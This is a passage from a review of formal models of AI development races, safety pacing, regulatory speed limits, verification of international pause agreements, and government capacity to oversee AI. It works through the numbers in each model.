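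Below that cutoff, firms that start level at the threshold can't sustain permanent pacing, because either can secure at least R by racing, whatever the other does. The cutoff for permanent racing is higher. It equals (1 − g)α, the growth a firm gives up by slowing down while its rival keeps racing, which is more than it would lose if both slowed. If the effective hazard exceeds this higher cutoff, a firm with a lead gains by waiting at the threshold until its rival catches up, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium.

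| Effective hazard | With g = 1/2, α = 2, β = 1 | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing; permanent pacing can't last |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing; permanent racing can't last |

Their numerical case falls in the middle region, with an effective hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3. Pacing is then worth 0.40 and racing 0.345, so both firms would be better off if both paced. But a firm with a small lead may face a rival that will race regardless. If the leader waits at the threshold until the rival catches up and then races again, it earns 0.340, slightly less than the 0.345 from racing at once. Each firm therefore does best by matching what it expects the other to do.

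Faster safety progress makes pacing more likely. If the hazard rate is 0.9 at any distance above the threshold, racing is the only possible outcome when g is below 0.1. Both outcomes are possible when g is between 0.1 and 0.55, and firms can't race permanently when g is higher. These ranges depend on the hazard jumping as soon as a firm crosses the threshold. If the hazard instead starts at zero and rises slowly with distance, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms do.

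The arrival date has a larger effect if AI arrives before safety is ready, because the firms then start above the threshold. They must pause to reach safety, and while they wait they run a risk and forgo growth. With the same constant hazard of 0.9, the equations imply that two equally capable firms will pause only if they are at most 0.06 units above the threshold, a wait of at most 0.12 units of time. If they are any further ahead, they race forever. If firms discount profits by 10 percent a year, a unit of time is 30 years, the hazard is 3 percent a year, and the longest wait they accept is just under four years. Near that limit, a slightly earlier arrival would lead the firms to race permanently instead of pacing.

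### Hidden progress

AI companies use models internally before releasing them, so rivals may not know how advanced a company is. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag L between building a model and deploying it. A firm that has promised to pace can therefore race for a period L before its rival finds out, which gives it a lead of L·(1 − g). The rival may then start racing too, but if both race at full speed, the firm that broke its promise keeps its lead.

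If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing fails however short the lag is, and if it is above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag. Between the cutoffs, pacing can survive lags up to some limit, provided that the hazard rate itself never exceeds the upper cutoff. With a constant hazard of 0.9, that limit is 0.61 units, or 18 years on the scale above. With a hazard of 0.55, just above the lower cutoff, it is 0.04 units, or 15 months. Secrecy is therefore most damaging where pacing is barely worthwhile. Firms could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, track their internal research.

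In this version, the lag also delays the danger, because an AI model creates no risk until its developer deploys it. This assumption fits poorly with a takeoff in which AI systems do research inside the company. If undeployed models are also dangerous, a firm that cheats takes on the risk immediately. Cheating is then less attractive than the formula implies, but a disaster could also happen before anyone outside the firm knew of the race.

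### Firms that stop for good

In the July game, Fudenberg and Koh ask how far firms will go before they stop. The game has no safety threshold, and a firm that stops can never start again. The hazard is step risk because it comes only from pushing the most advanced technology further, and it ends when the last firm stops. Both firms keep the profits from what they have already built.

If firms see each other's decisions immediately, they stop somewhere between two limits. The lower limit is the point where a firm would stop if its rival had never started. The upper limit is the point where a firm would stop if it kept believing, wrongly, that its rival was about to stop. No firm goes past the upper limit, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too. Even as the only firm still going, the rival would no longer gain enough from continuing to justify the risk.

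In one of their examples, each firm's profit depends on its own technology and its market share, and the hazard rate starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4. The lower and upper limits are then 1.9 and 3.5 units of time. Adding up the hazard gives a 44 percent chance of disaster by the lower limit and 78 percent by the upper one. If the firms always split the market evenly, whatever their technology, they would stop after one unit, with a 22 percent chance of disaster. Firms with perfect information do stop, but competition for market share can make them stop very late.

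A delay in detecting that a rival has stopped can prevent the firms from stopping at all. In the main example of delayed detection, the hazard rate is 1, so disaster would take one unit of time on average. Racing forever becomes an equilibrium if detection takes more than 15 units on average. The threshold is this high because survival is worth so much in the example that stopping is worthwhile even if the rival has just over a 6 percent chance of detecting the stop before disaster strikes. If detection takes less than 15 units on average, both firms always stop eventually. Each would still rather stop second, so they may go past the upper limit while each waits for the other. When detection is fast, the expected overshoot is roughly proportional to the average delay.

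Firms may also doubt that a rival is capable of stopping. Fudenberg and Koh add a chance that the rival is "crazy" and will race whatever happens. If detection takes two units of time on average in the same example, the results depend on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is rational:

| Chance that the rival is rational | Result |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Every equilibrium ends in disaster |
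| About 9% to 17% | Rational firms may stop at once or race forever |
| Above about 17% | Rational firms probably stop; at 50%, the chance that two of them race forever is at most 4.4% |

Faster detection can make firms less likely to stop. A firm that expects its rival to stop on an agreed date can keep racing until it sees proof that the rival has stopped. The faster that proof arrives, the less the firm loses by waiting for it, and if both firms wait, neither stops. When the chance of a rational rival is about 8 percent, the agreement to stop together fails if the average detection time falls below 2.3 units. A firm gains by stopping first and relying on its rival to follow only if detection takes less than 0.56 units. So a government that slightly improved monitoring among firms that barely trusted each other could unintentionally cause a race.

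The July results depend on the danger ending when development ends. If the risk persists at the level the firms have reached, they should stop when the growth rate of their profits falls to λ′/(r + λ), where r is the discount rate, λ is the hazard and λ′ is the rate at which the hazard rises with development. For example, with a discount rate of 10 percent and a hazard that rises by 0.05 per unit of development, firms whose profits grow by 10 percent would stop if the hazard were already 0.1 but continue if it were 0.9, because at the higher hazard they have little future left to protect. The ceiling also disappears if firms can restart after stopping, as they can in the September game, although the threat to restart can make a rival stop earlier.

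### Three laboratories in a takeoff

Neither game predicts how fast real companies would go, because the units of time and money are arbitrary. Gan adds a race to the takeoff model, in which a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Each of three laboratories chooses a constant share of its computing power to devote to capability research. Safety research always gets 5 percent, and customers get the rest. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, the laboratories compete for a commercial prize, and arriving a year before a rival multiplies a laboratory's odds against that rival by 2.5.

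If the laboratories race, each puts 50 percent of its computing power into capability research. A common rule that maximizes their joint payoff would cut this to 0.06 percent and stretch takeoff to 69 months, with a risk of about 6 percent. Gan also refits the model to a world in which full speed carries a 25 percent risk. In that world, a common rule would lower the risk to about 4 percent.

The gap between racing and the common rule has two causes. Laboratories compete for the prize, and speed helps each one win it at the others' expense. They also share the hazard. If only one of the three delays by a month, it removes a third of the hazard that a delay by all three would remove, but it suffers the full loss from its own late arrival. The table shows the results with these causes removed one at a time.

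| What governs the speed | Share for capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk | Share, 25% world | Length, 25% world | Risk, 25% world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% | 50% | 18 months | 25% |
| Prize contest only | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% | 3.1% | 37 months | 8% |
| Shared hazard only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% | 5.2% | 33 months | 10% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% | 0.72% | 48 months | 4% |

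The contest's share of the gap depends on which cause one removes first. In the more dangerous world, removing the contest first lowers the risk by 63 of the 69 percentage points, or 91 percent of the gap. Removing the shared-hazard problem first lowers it by 42 points, which leaves 27 points, or 39 percent, for the contest. The contest's share averages 65 percent across the two orders. In the 25 percent world it averages 44 percent, so the shared hazard is the larger cause there. The two causes reinforce each other, because a laboratory that ignores most of the hazard it removes by waiting gives three times as much weight to every private reason to hurry.

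The racing laboratory's decision can be written as a comparison. It accepts a further month of delay only if the value of a month (for a delay by all three) is at least

N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π.

N is the number of laboratories, r the monthly discount rate, κ the strength of the contest and π the prize's share of the industry's total value. With N = 3, r = 0.25 percent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the sum is 8.3 percent a month, of which the contest accounts for 7.5 percentage points. A common rule requires only r, or 0.25 percent, because someone still gets the prize if all the laboratories arrive together.

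The 18-month takeoff follows from an assumption about the speed of the race, since Gan sets κ so that racing laboratories choose a 50 percent share. The contest's contribution at that speed is whatever remains after accounting for discounting and the shared hazard. The 69 months are a result of the model, but they depend on computing power doubling every six months throughout. It would grow about 2,900-fold in that time, even though the industry had almost stopped improving its products.

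### Why a smaller research budget buys so little time

The common rule has to cut research almost to nothing because moderate cuts have little effect on the arrival date. Halving the research share from 50 to 25 percent moves arrival only from 18 to 22.1 months, because speed rises with the square root of computing power and the growth of computing power makes up part of the shortfall later. The arrival date T, in months, for a research share of x percent follows from

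2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50/x)·(2^(18/12) − 1).

To reach 30 months, a laboratory has to cut its share to 7.7 percent. A 7.7 percent share is also the best common rule if takeoff may last at most 12 months longer than at full speed, and it leaves a 47 percent risk. In *Risk Ceilings*, compute floors with the same maximum delay left a risk of only 16 percent, mainly because they also gave safety research 25 percent of the computing power instead of 5 percent.

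Slowing down can also add risk, because it prolongs exposure to existing models. On the full-speed path, the learning from a month of delay removes 10.8 percentage points of cumulative hazard and the added exposure puts back 2.6, for a net reduction of about 8.3 points (calculated from unrounded figures). If safety research achieved nothing, even a common rule would require the laboratories to race.

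Shorter takeoffs have a milder version of the same problem. If Gan puts the same 75 percent risk into a nine-month takeoff, learning still removes 11.0 points of risk a month, but exposure adds 6.4. Because a month of delay now reduces risk by less, laboratories race harder. With competition as strong as before, they put 95 percent of their computing power into capability research, the most the model allows, and finish in seven months.

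The calibration fails for takeoffs shorter than about 13 months, because no strength of contest then makes laboratories choose the 50 percent share. It also fails if the 12-month pause used to estimate safety productivity would leave a risk above about 49 percent, or if state hazard makes up more than about 79 percent of the total.

The most awkward limit of this explanation of the race is that it requires a risk of at least about 11.8 percent at full speed. At a 10 percent risk, a month of delay on the full-speed path is worth only 0.63 percent, less than the 0.75 percent needed to offset discounting and the shared hazard. Laboratories would then go faster than the assumed speed even without a contest. If the risk is 5 to 10 percent, as surveys of AI researchers have estimated, the explanation doesn't work. That doesn't mean racing would stop, because laboratories that see little danger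 have even less reason to wait.

The model can also estimate how much preparation before takeoff reduces risk when laboratories race. Suppose safety researchers had one more year before the Automated Coder arrived and learned as much as in a year of takeoff. If the laboratories kept the same speed, the risk would fall from 75 to 39 percent. But the value of a month would also fall, so the laboratories would raise their research share to 95 percent and finish in 14.6 months. The model's equations then give a risk of 45 percent. The extra year would still reduce the risk by 30 percentage points, about a sixth less than if the laboratories had not sped up.

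The number of competitors has a larger effect than that. Two laboratories would take 27.7 months to finish, with a 53 percent risk, while four or five would take 14.6 months, with an 81 percent risk. In these figures, the industry's total hazard at a given speed is the same however many laboratories compete. If each new laboratory instead adds its own hazard, laboratories may slow down as the field grows, but the total risk still rises in all the cases Gan tried, from one laboratory to five.

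### Pledges, audits and open source

One careful laboratory can't do much in this model. If it adopts the common rule's 0.06 percent share alone, its two rivals slow from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. That is 27 percent of the reduction the same rule would achieve if it bound all three laboratories. A voluntary promise by all three wouldn't last, since each would gain by breaking it.

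Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called the one-page document "morally binding" and that Amodei called it only "a start". The accord calls for each company to have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor and an independent board committee. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. It sets no penalties but leaves open the possibility of later laws.

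Because the accord puts no limit on speed, Gan concludes that it won't slow the race. It could still lower the risk by making laboratories work harder on safety. If every laboratory raised its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the risk would fall from 75 to 54 percent, even though the laboratories would also raise their capability share from 50 to 75 percent by diverting resources from their customers. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would be about 4 percent.

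The conclusion about speed follows from the assumption that laboratories choose one research share and keep it. Gan acknowledges that strategies that respond to rivals could change the speed of the race. In the September game, firms can sustain pacing without any law if the danger is high enough and each can see what the other is doing. An auditor who told rivals about a company's internal progress would help, but the accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results, so rivals may not get the information they need to believe a promise to slow down.

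Surprisingly, he finds that laboratories could replace a common rule by all publishing their capability research immediately. They would then work from the same frontier and arrive together, so none could win the prize by moving faster. Each laboratory's research would also bring forward everyone's arrival and raise the shared hazard in the same proportion, so each would weigh the full danger against the full gain. Their combined effort would fall to the level set by the common rule. Removing only the contest would leave each laboratory at 0.33 percent, but complete openness brings the average down to 0.06 percent.

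This result depends on publication being complete and immediate. A delay gives the laboratory that made the discovery a head start, and keeping research private restores the incentive to race. Publication also helps foreign competitors, which the model leaves out. Gan treats catastrophe as a loss of control over misaligned AI, so the result doesn't account for deliberate harm using published methods. It supports sharing among laboratories that all slow down in response, but it doesn't show that open source makes AI safe.

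Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, study a pact in which the leader shares some technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. Keeping such a pact can sometimes be in both sides' interest, even without outside enforcement. When the rewards for being first are high, whether the two sides can avoid a race depends on the size of the gap between them.

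### Where safety progress comes from

Waiting has a different benefit in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, in which two states compete to be the first to use a powerful technology. In each period, a state can deploy the technology or wait. While it waits, its technical knowledge grows by chance, and it can use that knowledge to make the technology either more capable or safer. A more capable version is more likely to win the race, but also to cause a disaster that harms both states.

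Waiting is risky because the rival may deploy first. A state may therefore use a technology it knows to be dangerous, partly to win and partly to stop its rival from deploying something worse. The draft's example is the atomic bomb. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His calculations were wrong, but some worry remained until the first test in 1945. The American government went ahead, in part because it had feared a German bomb.

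In this game, better safety knowledge makes each version of the technology safer, but it can also lead states to deploy a more capable and more dangerous version than before. If the technology is still quite unsafe, the second effect can outweigh the first and raise the overall danger. Beyond a certain level of safety, further improvements always help. That level is lower when the states are more hostile, because hostile states are already taking large risks. In Gan's model, when safety research is 25 to 100 percent more productive, laboratories respond by racing faster, but this cancels only 26 to 34 percent of the reduction in risk.

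These disagreements about the value of time come mainly from different assumptions about what makes AI safer.

| Model | Source of safety progress | What happens when developers slow down |
|---|---|---|
| Fudenberg and Koh, September | A threshold that rises at a fixed speed, whatever the firms do | Safety catches up with capability |
| Fudenberg and Koh, July | None | The danger ends once both have stopped |
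| Gan | Safety research in the laboratories, at a fixed share of computing power | Later models are less dangerous, but existing ones stay in use longer |
| *Safety Not Guaranteed* | The states' own technical knowledge, which grows by chance | States can deploy a safer version, but a rival may catch up or act first |

In the July game, starting the whole race later does not change the risk, because nobody learns anything in the meantime. In the September game, the extra time helps most if it brings safety close enough to capability for the firms to accept a pause. In Gan's equations, a year of research before takeoff lowers the hazard of every later model. Two rival states might use that year to make their technology safer, or the laggard might use it to catch up enough with the leader to gamble on winning.

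In all of these models, at least with the numbers used in the papers, slowing development does not slow safety progress. That may be wrong, because safety researchers learn partly by studying the newest systems. In the September game, with a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing stops being worthwhile if the threshold's speed falls below 0.1. If holding back capability slowed safety research that much, the firms would go back to racing.

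## Adding regulators and agreements that need time

Firms that can't trust each other to slow down might accept a limit set by their government. But governments usually know less about the technology than the firms do, and they can't limit foreign rivals. In models of regulation, time is therefore mainly a chance to learn. Gan's model of international agreements focuses on how long each country has to respond if the other cheats.

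### Waiting for bad news

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how quickly an economy should adopt a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may turn out to have very harmful uses, an outcome they call a disaster. If a disaster happens, sectors that already use the new technology switch back to the old one if they can, but each has probability η of being unable to.

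At the start, nobody knows whether a disaster is coming. If μ is the probability that it is, and λ is the yearly rate at which it would then happen, each quiet period lowers the estimate:

μ′ = −λ·μ·(1 − μ).

A sector should switch to the new technology when

α·Q_N − Q_O > μ·λ·η·[Q_O/(ρ − g_O) − (α − δ)·Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

Q_N and Q_O are the qualities of the new and old technologies, which grow at rates g_N and g_O. α measures how well the new technology suits the sector, δ is the damage it would do there after a disaster, and ρ is the discount rate. The left side is the immediate gain from switching, and the right side is the expected loss from being stuck with a harmful technology.

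In their example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20 percent, λ is 5 percent a year, half the sectors would be stuck, and damages range from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows by 2 percent a year and the discount rate is 4 percent. They find that full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8 percent. Their formula also gives the steps in between:

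| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is still coming | Sectors using the technology, 2.6% growth | Sectors using it, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1.2% | 100% | 100% |

The better technology takes longer to spread because its damages grow with its capabilities. Its benefits also grow almost as fast as the planner discounts them, so delaying them by a few years loses little of their value.

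Firms adopt too early because they count only part of the damage. If a firm counts only the square root of the damage multiple (two instead of four, for example), full adoption comes after about 31 years instead of 43 in one case, and 40 instead of 59 in the other. A regulator could correct this with a tax on use, or partly correct it by barring the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date.

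In this model, waiting gives a hidden danger time to appear before many sectors depend on the technology, but it doesn't make the technology any safer. At 2.6 percent growth, the first sector adopts after about 18 years. If the danger is real, there is about a 60 percent chance that it has appeared by then. The 18 years start when the technology becomes available, so an arrival five years earlier would not raise the risk unless firms also shortened the wait.

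### When people learn only from use

For simplicity, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns equally fast however many sectors use the technology. They argue that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. Gans calls this "lab learning" and shows what happens when the assumption is dropped in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024 manuscript, final version 2025).

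His model has two periods. A planner chooses the share x of possible AI uses to allow in the first period. If AI is harmful, the harm shows itself with probability x. If no harm appears, the planner's estimate falls from μ to

μ(1 − x) / [μ(1 − x) + 1 − μ].

With no use, x is zero and the estimate doesn't change, however long the planner waits.

Let b be the benefit from full use in one period, d the damage if AI is harmful, and β the weight on the second period. If the planner can withdraw AI after seeing harm, full use from the start is best when

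μ ≤ (1 + β)·b / (d + β·b).

Gans's manuscript has a minus sign in the denominator, but the payoffs in his proof imply it should be a plus. With a benefit of 1, a damage of 4 and a β of 0.9, the limit is 39 percent. A planner who couldn't learn anything would stop at 25 percent.

The next table applies his model to two planners with these values. One thinks AI is 20 percent likely to be harmful, and the other thinks it is 28 percent likely. In the laboratory rows, tests reveal a real harm half the time.

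| How the planner learns | Can AI be withdrawn? | First-period use, 20% chance of harm | First-period use, 28% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Either | 100% | 0% |
| From use | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| From use | No | 69% | 42% |
| From laboratory tests | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| From laboratory tests | No | 0% | 0% |

The optimistic planner waits for the laboratory results if AI can't be withdrawn, as Acemoglu and Lensman would advise. But if people can discover harm only by using AI, the optimistic planner allows most uses immediately, and even the pessimistic planner allows some.

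Gans has the better argument about ordinary harms. Economic Policy's summary of his argument, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, gives misinformation, disruption to education and lost jobs as examples. These harms depend on how millions of people react. His argument doesn't extend to a catastrophe that kills everyone, because nobody would be left to apply the lesson in the second period. He says he is mainly concerned with harms that have precedents.

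Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption has a different weakness when applied to catastrophes. In their model, a quiet year is good news even if no sector uses the technology. But ten quiet years would reveal almost nothing about a dangerous AI that developers kept switched off and nobody tested. The most useful evidence about catastrophic risks would come from tests and small-scale use that reveal warning signs without letting the system do irreparable harm. Acemoglu and Lensman leave such experiments for future work.

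### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

In Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), people learn both by doing, as a firm scales up a technology, and by waiting, as side effects have time to appear. The firm can never scale back down. It knows at least as much as the regulator, and it gains more from success or suffers less from failure than society does.

The proposed rule is an adaptive speed limit, which caps the technology's level at each date and adjusts the cap as evidence arrives. The regulator finds the cap by working out how it would run the technology itself, using only its own information. The firm may go more slowly than the cap allows, but not faster.

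Under this rule, society can expect to do at least as well as if the regulator had been in charge, whatever the firm secretly knows and however little it cares about harm to others. No other rule guarantees more. The guarantee holds because a firm that is more willing than society to take risks will hold back only if it has a strong reason to, and in that case society also gains from its caution.

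For a small example with invented numbers, suppose a technology is 20 percent likely to be dangerous and the regulator plans for ten years without discounting. A trial brings a yearly benefit of 1 if the technology is safe and a yearly loss of 1 if it is dangerous. Wider use brings 3 or −10, and full release 7 or −200. Starting the trial exposes half of all dangerous technologies, moving to wider use exposes half of those that remain, and each further year exposes another 30 percent. The best plan is then:

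| Years | Highest level allowed if no warning has appeared | Chance of danger just before the step | Chance just after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Trial | 20% | 11% |
| 3–6 | Wider use | 5.8% | 3.0% |
| 7–10 | Full release | 0.7% | – |

If a warning appears, the cap stays at the current level for good. The chance that a dangerous technology reaches full release is 0.6 percent. A firm that counted only a tenth of the harm would choose full release in year 2, and that chance would then be 3.5 percent.

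Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, when the technology has a finite number of levels, this is the only rule that both provides the full guarantee and never gives a regulator a reason to abandon it partway. That matters because governments find it hard to bind their successors.

The guarantee holds whatever the firm privately knows or wants, but it can fail if the regulator makes a mistake. For example, if waiting exposed 10 percent of dangers a year instead of 30, a regulator who followed the same schedule would let a dangerous technology reach full release with 2.7 percent probability. Koh and Sanguanmoo don't say where the limits for AI should be or how to enforce them.

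*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* uses another standard for choosing a rule under uncertainty, selecting the fixed rule with the smallest maximum regret. Regret is the extra probability of catastrophe compared with what a fully informed regulator could have achieved. A fixed rule can't respond to new evidence, but choosing one this way doesn't require a prior estimate of how well safety research works.

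### How long countries can verify a pause

A domestic speed limit doesn't bind a foreign rival. *Agreements Have a Clock* puts two countries into Gan's takeoff model, with the follower six months behind the leader. The follower's capability, F_B, grows through its own research and by copying from the leader, whose capability is F:

F_B′ = own research + δ·(F − F_B).

Copying closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month and accounts for 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. If the leader stops, the follower has less left to copy each month, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six.

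If both countries agree to pause, the gap between them stays the same, but their computing power keeps doubling every six months. A hidden project that starts later therefore runs faster. A project that starts on the first day of the pause would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. One that starts a year into the pause would need 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years would need 5.7.

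The other country has only that long to discover the project and restart its own research. If inspectors discover hidden projects at a rate of m per month, they catch one within w months with probability 1 − e^(−m·w). Gan chooses illustrative payoffs of 2.5 for pausing, 3.2 for cheating successfully and 1.0 for an open race, which is also what a country gets if inspectors catch it. Cheating doesn't pay if

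m ≥ (1/w)·ln[(3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0)] = 0.383/w.

Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27·m, and neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race, so m can be at most 0.0556. The two conditions can both hold only if w is at least 6.89 months.

| Month of the pause | Time a hidden project needs | Monitoring needed, m | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
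|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

In month 18.9, the value falls below 1.0, the payoff from racing. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but the countries would no longer want to pay for the inspections. Even before then, inspections make cheating unprofitable only on average, and a hidden project would still succeed 68 percent of the time at the required level of monitoring.

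The date depends heavily on the inputs:

| Change | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| A country needs two months to restart its research | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research, under inspection | 25.5 |
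| Equal countries, where a 12-month lead would be decisive | 12.4 |
| Equal countries, where a six-month lead would be decisive | Never |

Gan compares these dates with the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause from 2035 and restart in 2040. All the dates in the table fall well short of that five-year pause, although the example covers only 36 months.

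In this model, a 12-month pause that held would lower the global risk from 80 to 27 percent, and a 24-month pause would lower it to 7 percent. However, these figures assume that the danger ends everywhere when the first country completes its takeoff. If the follower's takeoff also ran to completion, the risk after a 24-month pause would be 79 percent.

Gan's payoffs also assume that a race carries a 40 percent risk of catastrophe, while his takeoff model puts the risk at 80 percent. At 80 percent, a country that discovered cheating would at first rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart wouldn't deter cheating. Safety research during the pause makes the threat believable after about six months, and the agreement can then hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. The example also treats a temporary lead as valuable in itself. A follower that cheated from the first day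 would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would still finish first after restarting on schedule.

Years spent developing cheaper inspections before a pause would therefore help an agreement last, while each month of the pause makes it harder to keep. It gets harder only because computing power keeps growing, which Gan takes as given. By his equations, if the treaty also froze computing power from the first day, a hidden project would need about 15 months to catch up, whenever it started.

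### Governance capacity as a stock

None of these models explains how a government becomes better at governing AI. The safety threshold in Fudenberg and Koh's September game can represent the readiness of institutions, but it rises at a fixed speed whatever anyone does. Cook and Corlouer's stock of influence can include passing a policy, but it measures what one funder has achieved. Koh and Sanguanmoo let a dangerous technology become safe at some rate, partly because laws take time to write, and Gans discusses paying for the ability to limit harm, but this ability does not accumulate from year to year in either paper.

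*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) compares the growth of AI capability with the growth of people's capacity to control it. It notes that even a constant gap between the two may be too wide, and that a claim that the gap is growing requires measuring both on the same scale. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of how countries learn to manage AI, gives an equation for this capacity. The capacity grows by the share of new opportunities that institutions turn into lasting skills, minus what they lose. The review assigns no values to these terms and doesn't connect them to catastrophe.

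The simplest complete model would add that connection. As an illustration only:

C′ = χ·I − d·C

H = H0·e^(−κ·(C − C0)).

C is governance capacity, I is the yearly intake, χ is the share of the intake that becomes lasting capacity, and d is the share of capacity lost each year. H is the cumulative hazard if AI arrives when capacity is C. H equals H0 at today's capacity, C0, and κ measures how much capacity lowers H.

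Suppose capacity means the number of government staff who can assess an advanced AI system without its developer's help. A government has 50 such staff and trains 100 people a year, 60 of whom reach that standard. It loses 20 percent of its qualified staff each year, mostly to AI companies. The risk of catastrophe today is 50 percent, and each additional 100 qualified staff lower the cumulative hazard by a fifth.

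| Arrival | Qualified staff | Risk | Risk if only 10% leave each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50 | 50% | 50% |
| In 5 years | 208 | 39% | 35% |
| In 10 years | 266 | 35% | 27% |
| In 15 years | 288 | 34% | 23% |

The first five years of preparation lower the risk by 11 percentage points and the next five by only 4, because the number of staff leaving soon almost equals the number joining. Halving staff departures lowers the risk at ten years by more than another five years of preparation would. If this model is roughly right, a government with high staff turnover gains little from a long delay.

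To replace the invented numbers, researchers would need records that few governments publish. *Who Can Change Course?* suggests treating training courses as evidence of intake, a team that later carries out an independent evaluation as evidence of conversion, and the departure of essential experts after a project as evidence of loss. Budgets and staff totals aren't enough, because the same totals are compatible with very different values of χ and d.

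κ is the hardest number to find. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) compares administrative capacity with recorded AI incidents within countries over time, but doesn't claim to measure capacity's effect on safety. A more capable government may notice and report more failures, which would make capacity look harmful. Ordinary incidents also don't show how well the same staff would prevent a takeover.

### If institutions act only after a crisis

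A serious objection to this equation is that governments ignore a problem until something goes wrong and then act quickly, rather than becoming more capable over time. If so, preparation time matters only because it makes a crisis that prompts them to act more likely to happen before dangerous AI arrives.

The example can represent this by replacing steady hiring with hiring prompted by crises. Suppose that each year there is a 10 percent chance of a crisis that leads the government to hire 600 qualified people, which keeps the average yearly intake the same as before. With an arrival in five years, the average risk is about 41 percent, compared with 39 percent under steady hiring, but the outcomes vary far more. There is a 59 percent chance of no crisis in the five years, and in that case staff numbers fall to 18 and the risk rises to 52 percent.

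The objection is stronger if AI itself causes the crises, because postponing AI would then postpone the warnings too. Extra years before the first harmful systems would achieve nothing. The useful period would run from the first serious but survivable accident to the arrival of AI that could cause a catastrophe, and it could last only months even if a government had decades of notice.

A crisis may also damage the capacity to prevent the next one. Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* that each emergency uses up funds and moves experts from prevention to response. In his model, institutions lose up to 8 percent of their capacity a year by delegating decisions to AI and up to 9 percent by leaving skills unused. He estimates that without reform the loss becomes irreversible after about 18 years, or about 38 if prevention has a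 protected budget. These dates deserve little weight because the model is meant for a world that already has AGI, and one source for the rate of skill loss is *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, a psychology paper about individual memory rather than institutional skills.

His protected budget is still a sensible reply to the objection, because it would keep the intake going when nothing is wrong. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* proposes that rules for new technologies should by default include a process for updating them as regulators learn. If a law fixes the dates of those reviews, officials have to act on schedule even without a crisis.

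## Setting the numbers and testing how much the arrival date matters

Few of the inputs in these models are measurements. McAleese and Cook mostly guessed theirs, and Gan fitted the productivity of safety research to the AI Futures Project's illustrative figures. A model with guessed inputs can still show which assumptions matter, but it can't show how much the arrival date matters if the author chose the inputs in a way that already determined the answer.

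### Where the inputs come from

Arrival dates have more evidence behind them than most of the other inputs, but they still depend heavily on judgment. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gives a simple formula for estimating when the Automated Coder will arrive. The formula uses three numbers: how much AI already speeds up programmers at the leading companies, how long the excess of that speed-up over 1 takes to double, and how large the speed-up will be when the Automated Coder arrives. Daniel Kokotajlo's median guesses were a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a speed-up of 20 on arrival. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives an arrival date of May 2028.

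The evidence for the current speed-up was conflicting. A METR study found a factor of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7 for AI research labour as a whole. Changing the value in the formula from 2 to 1.2 moves the date to May 2029, and changing it to 4 moves the date to September 2027.

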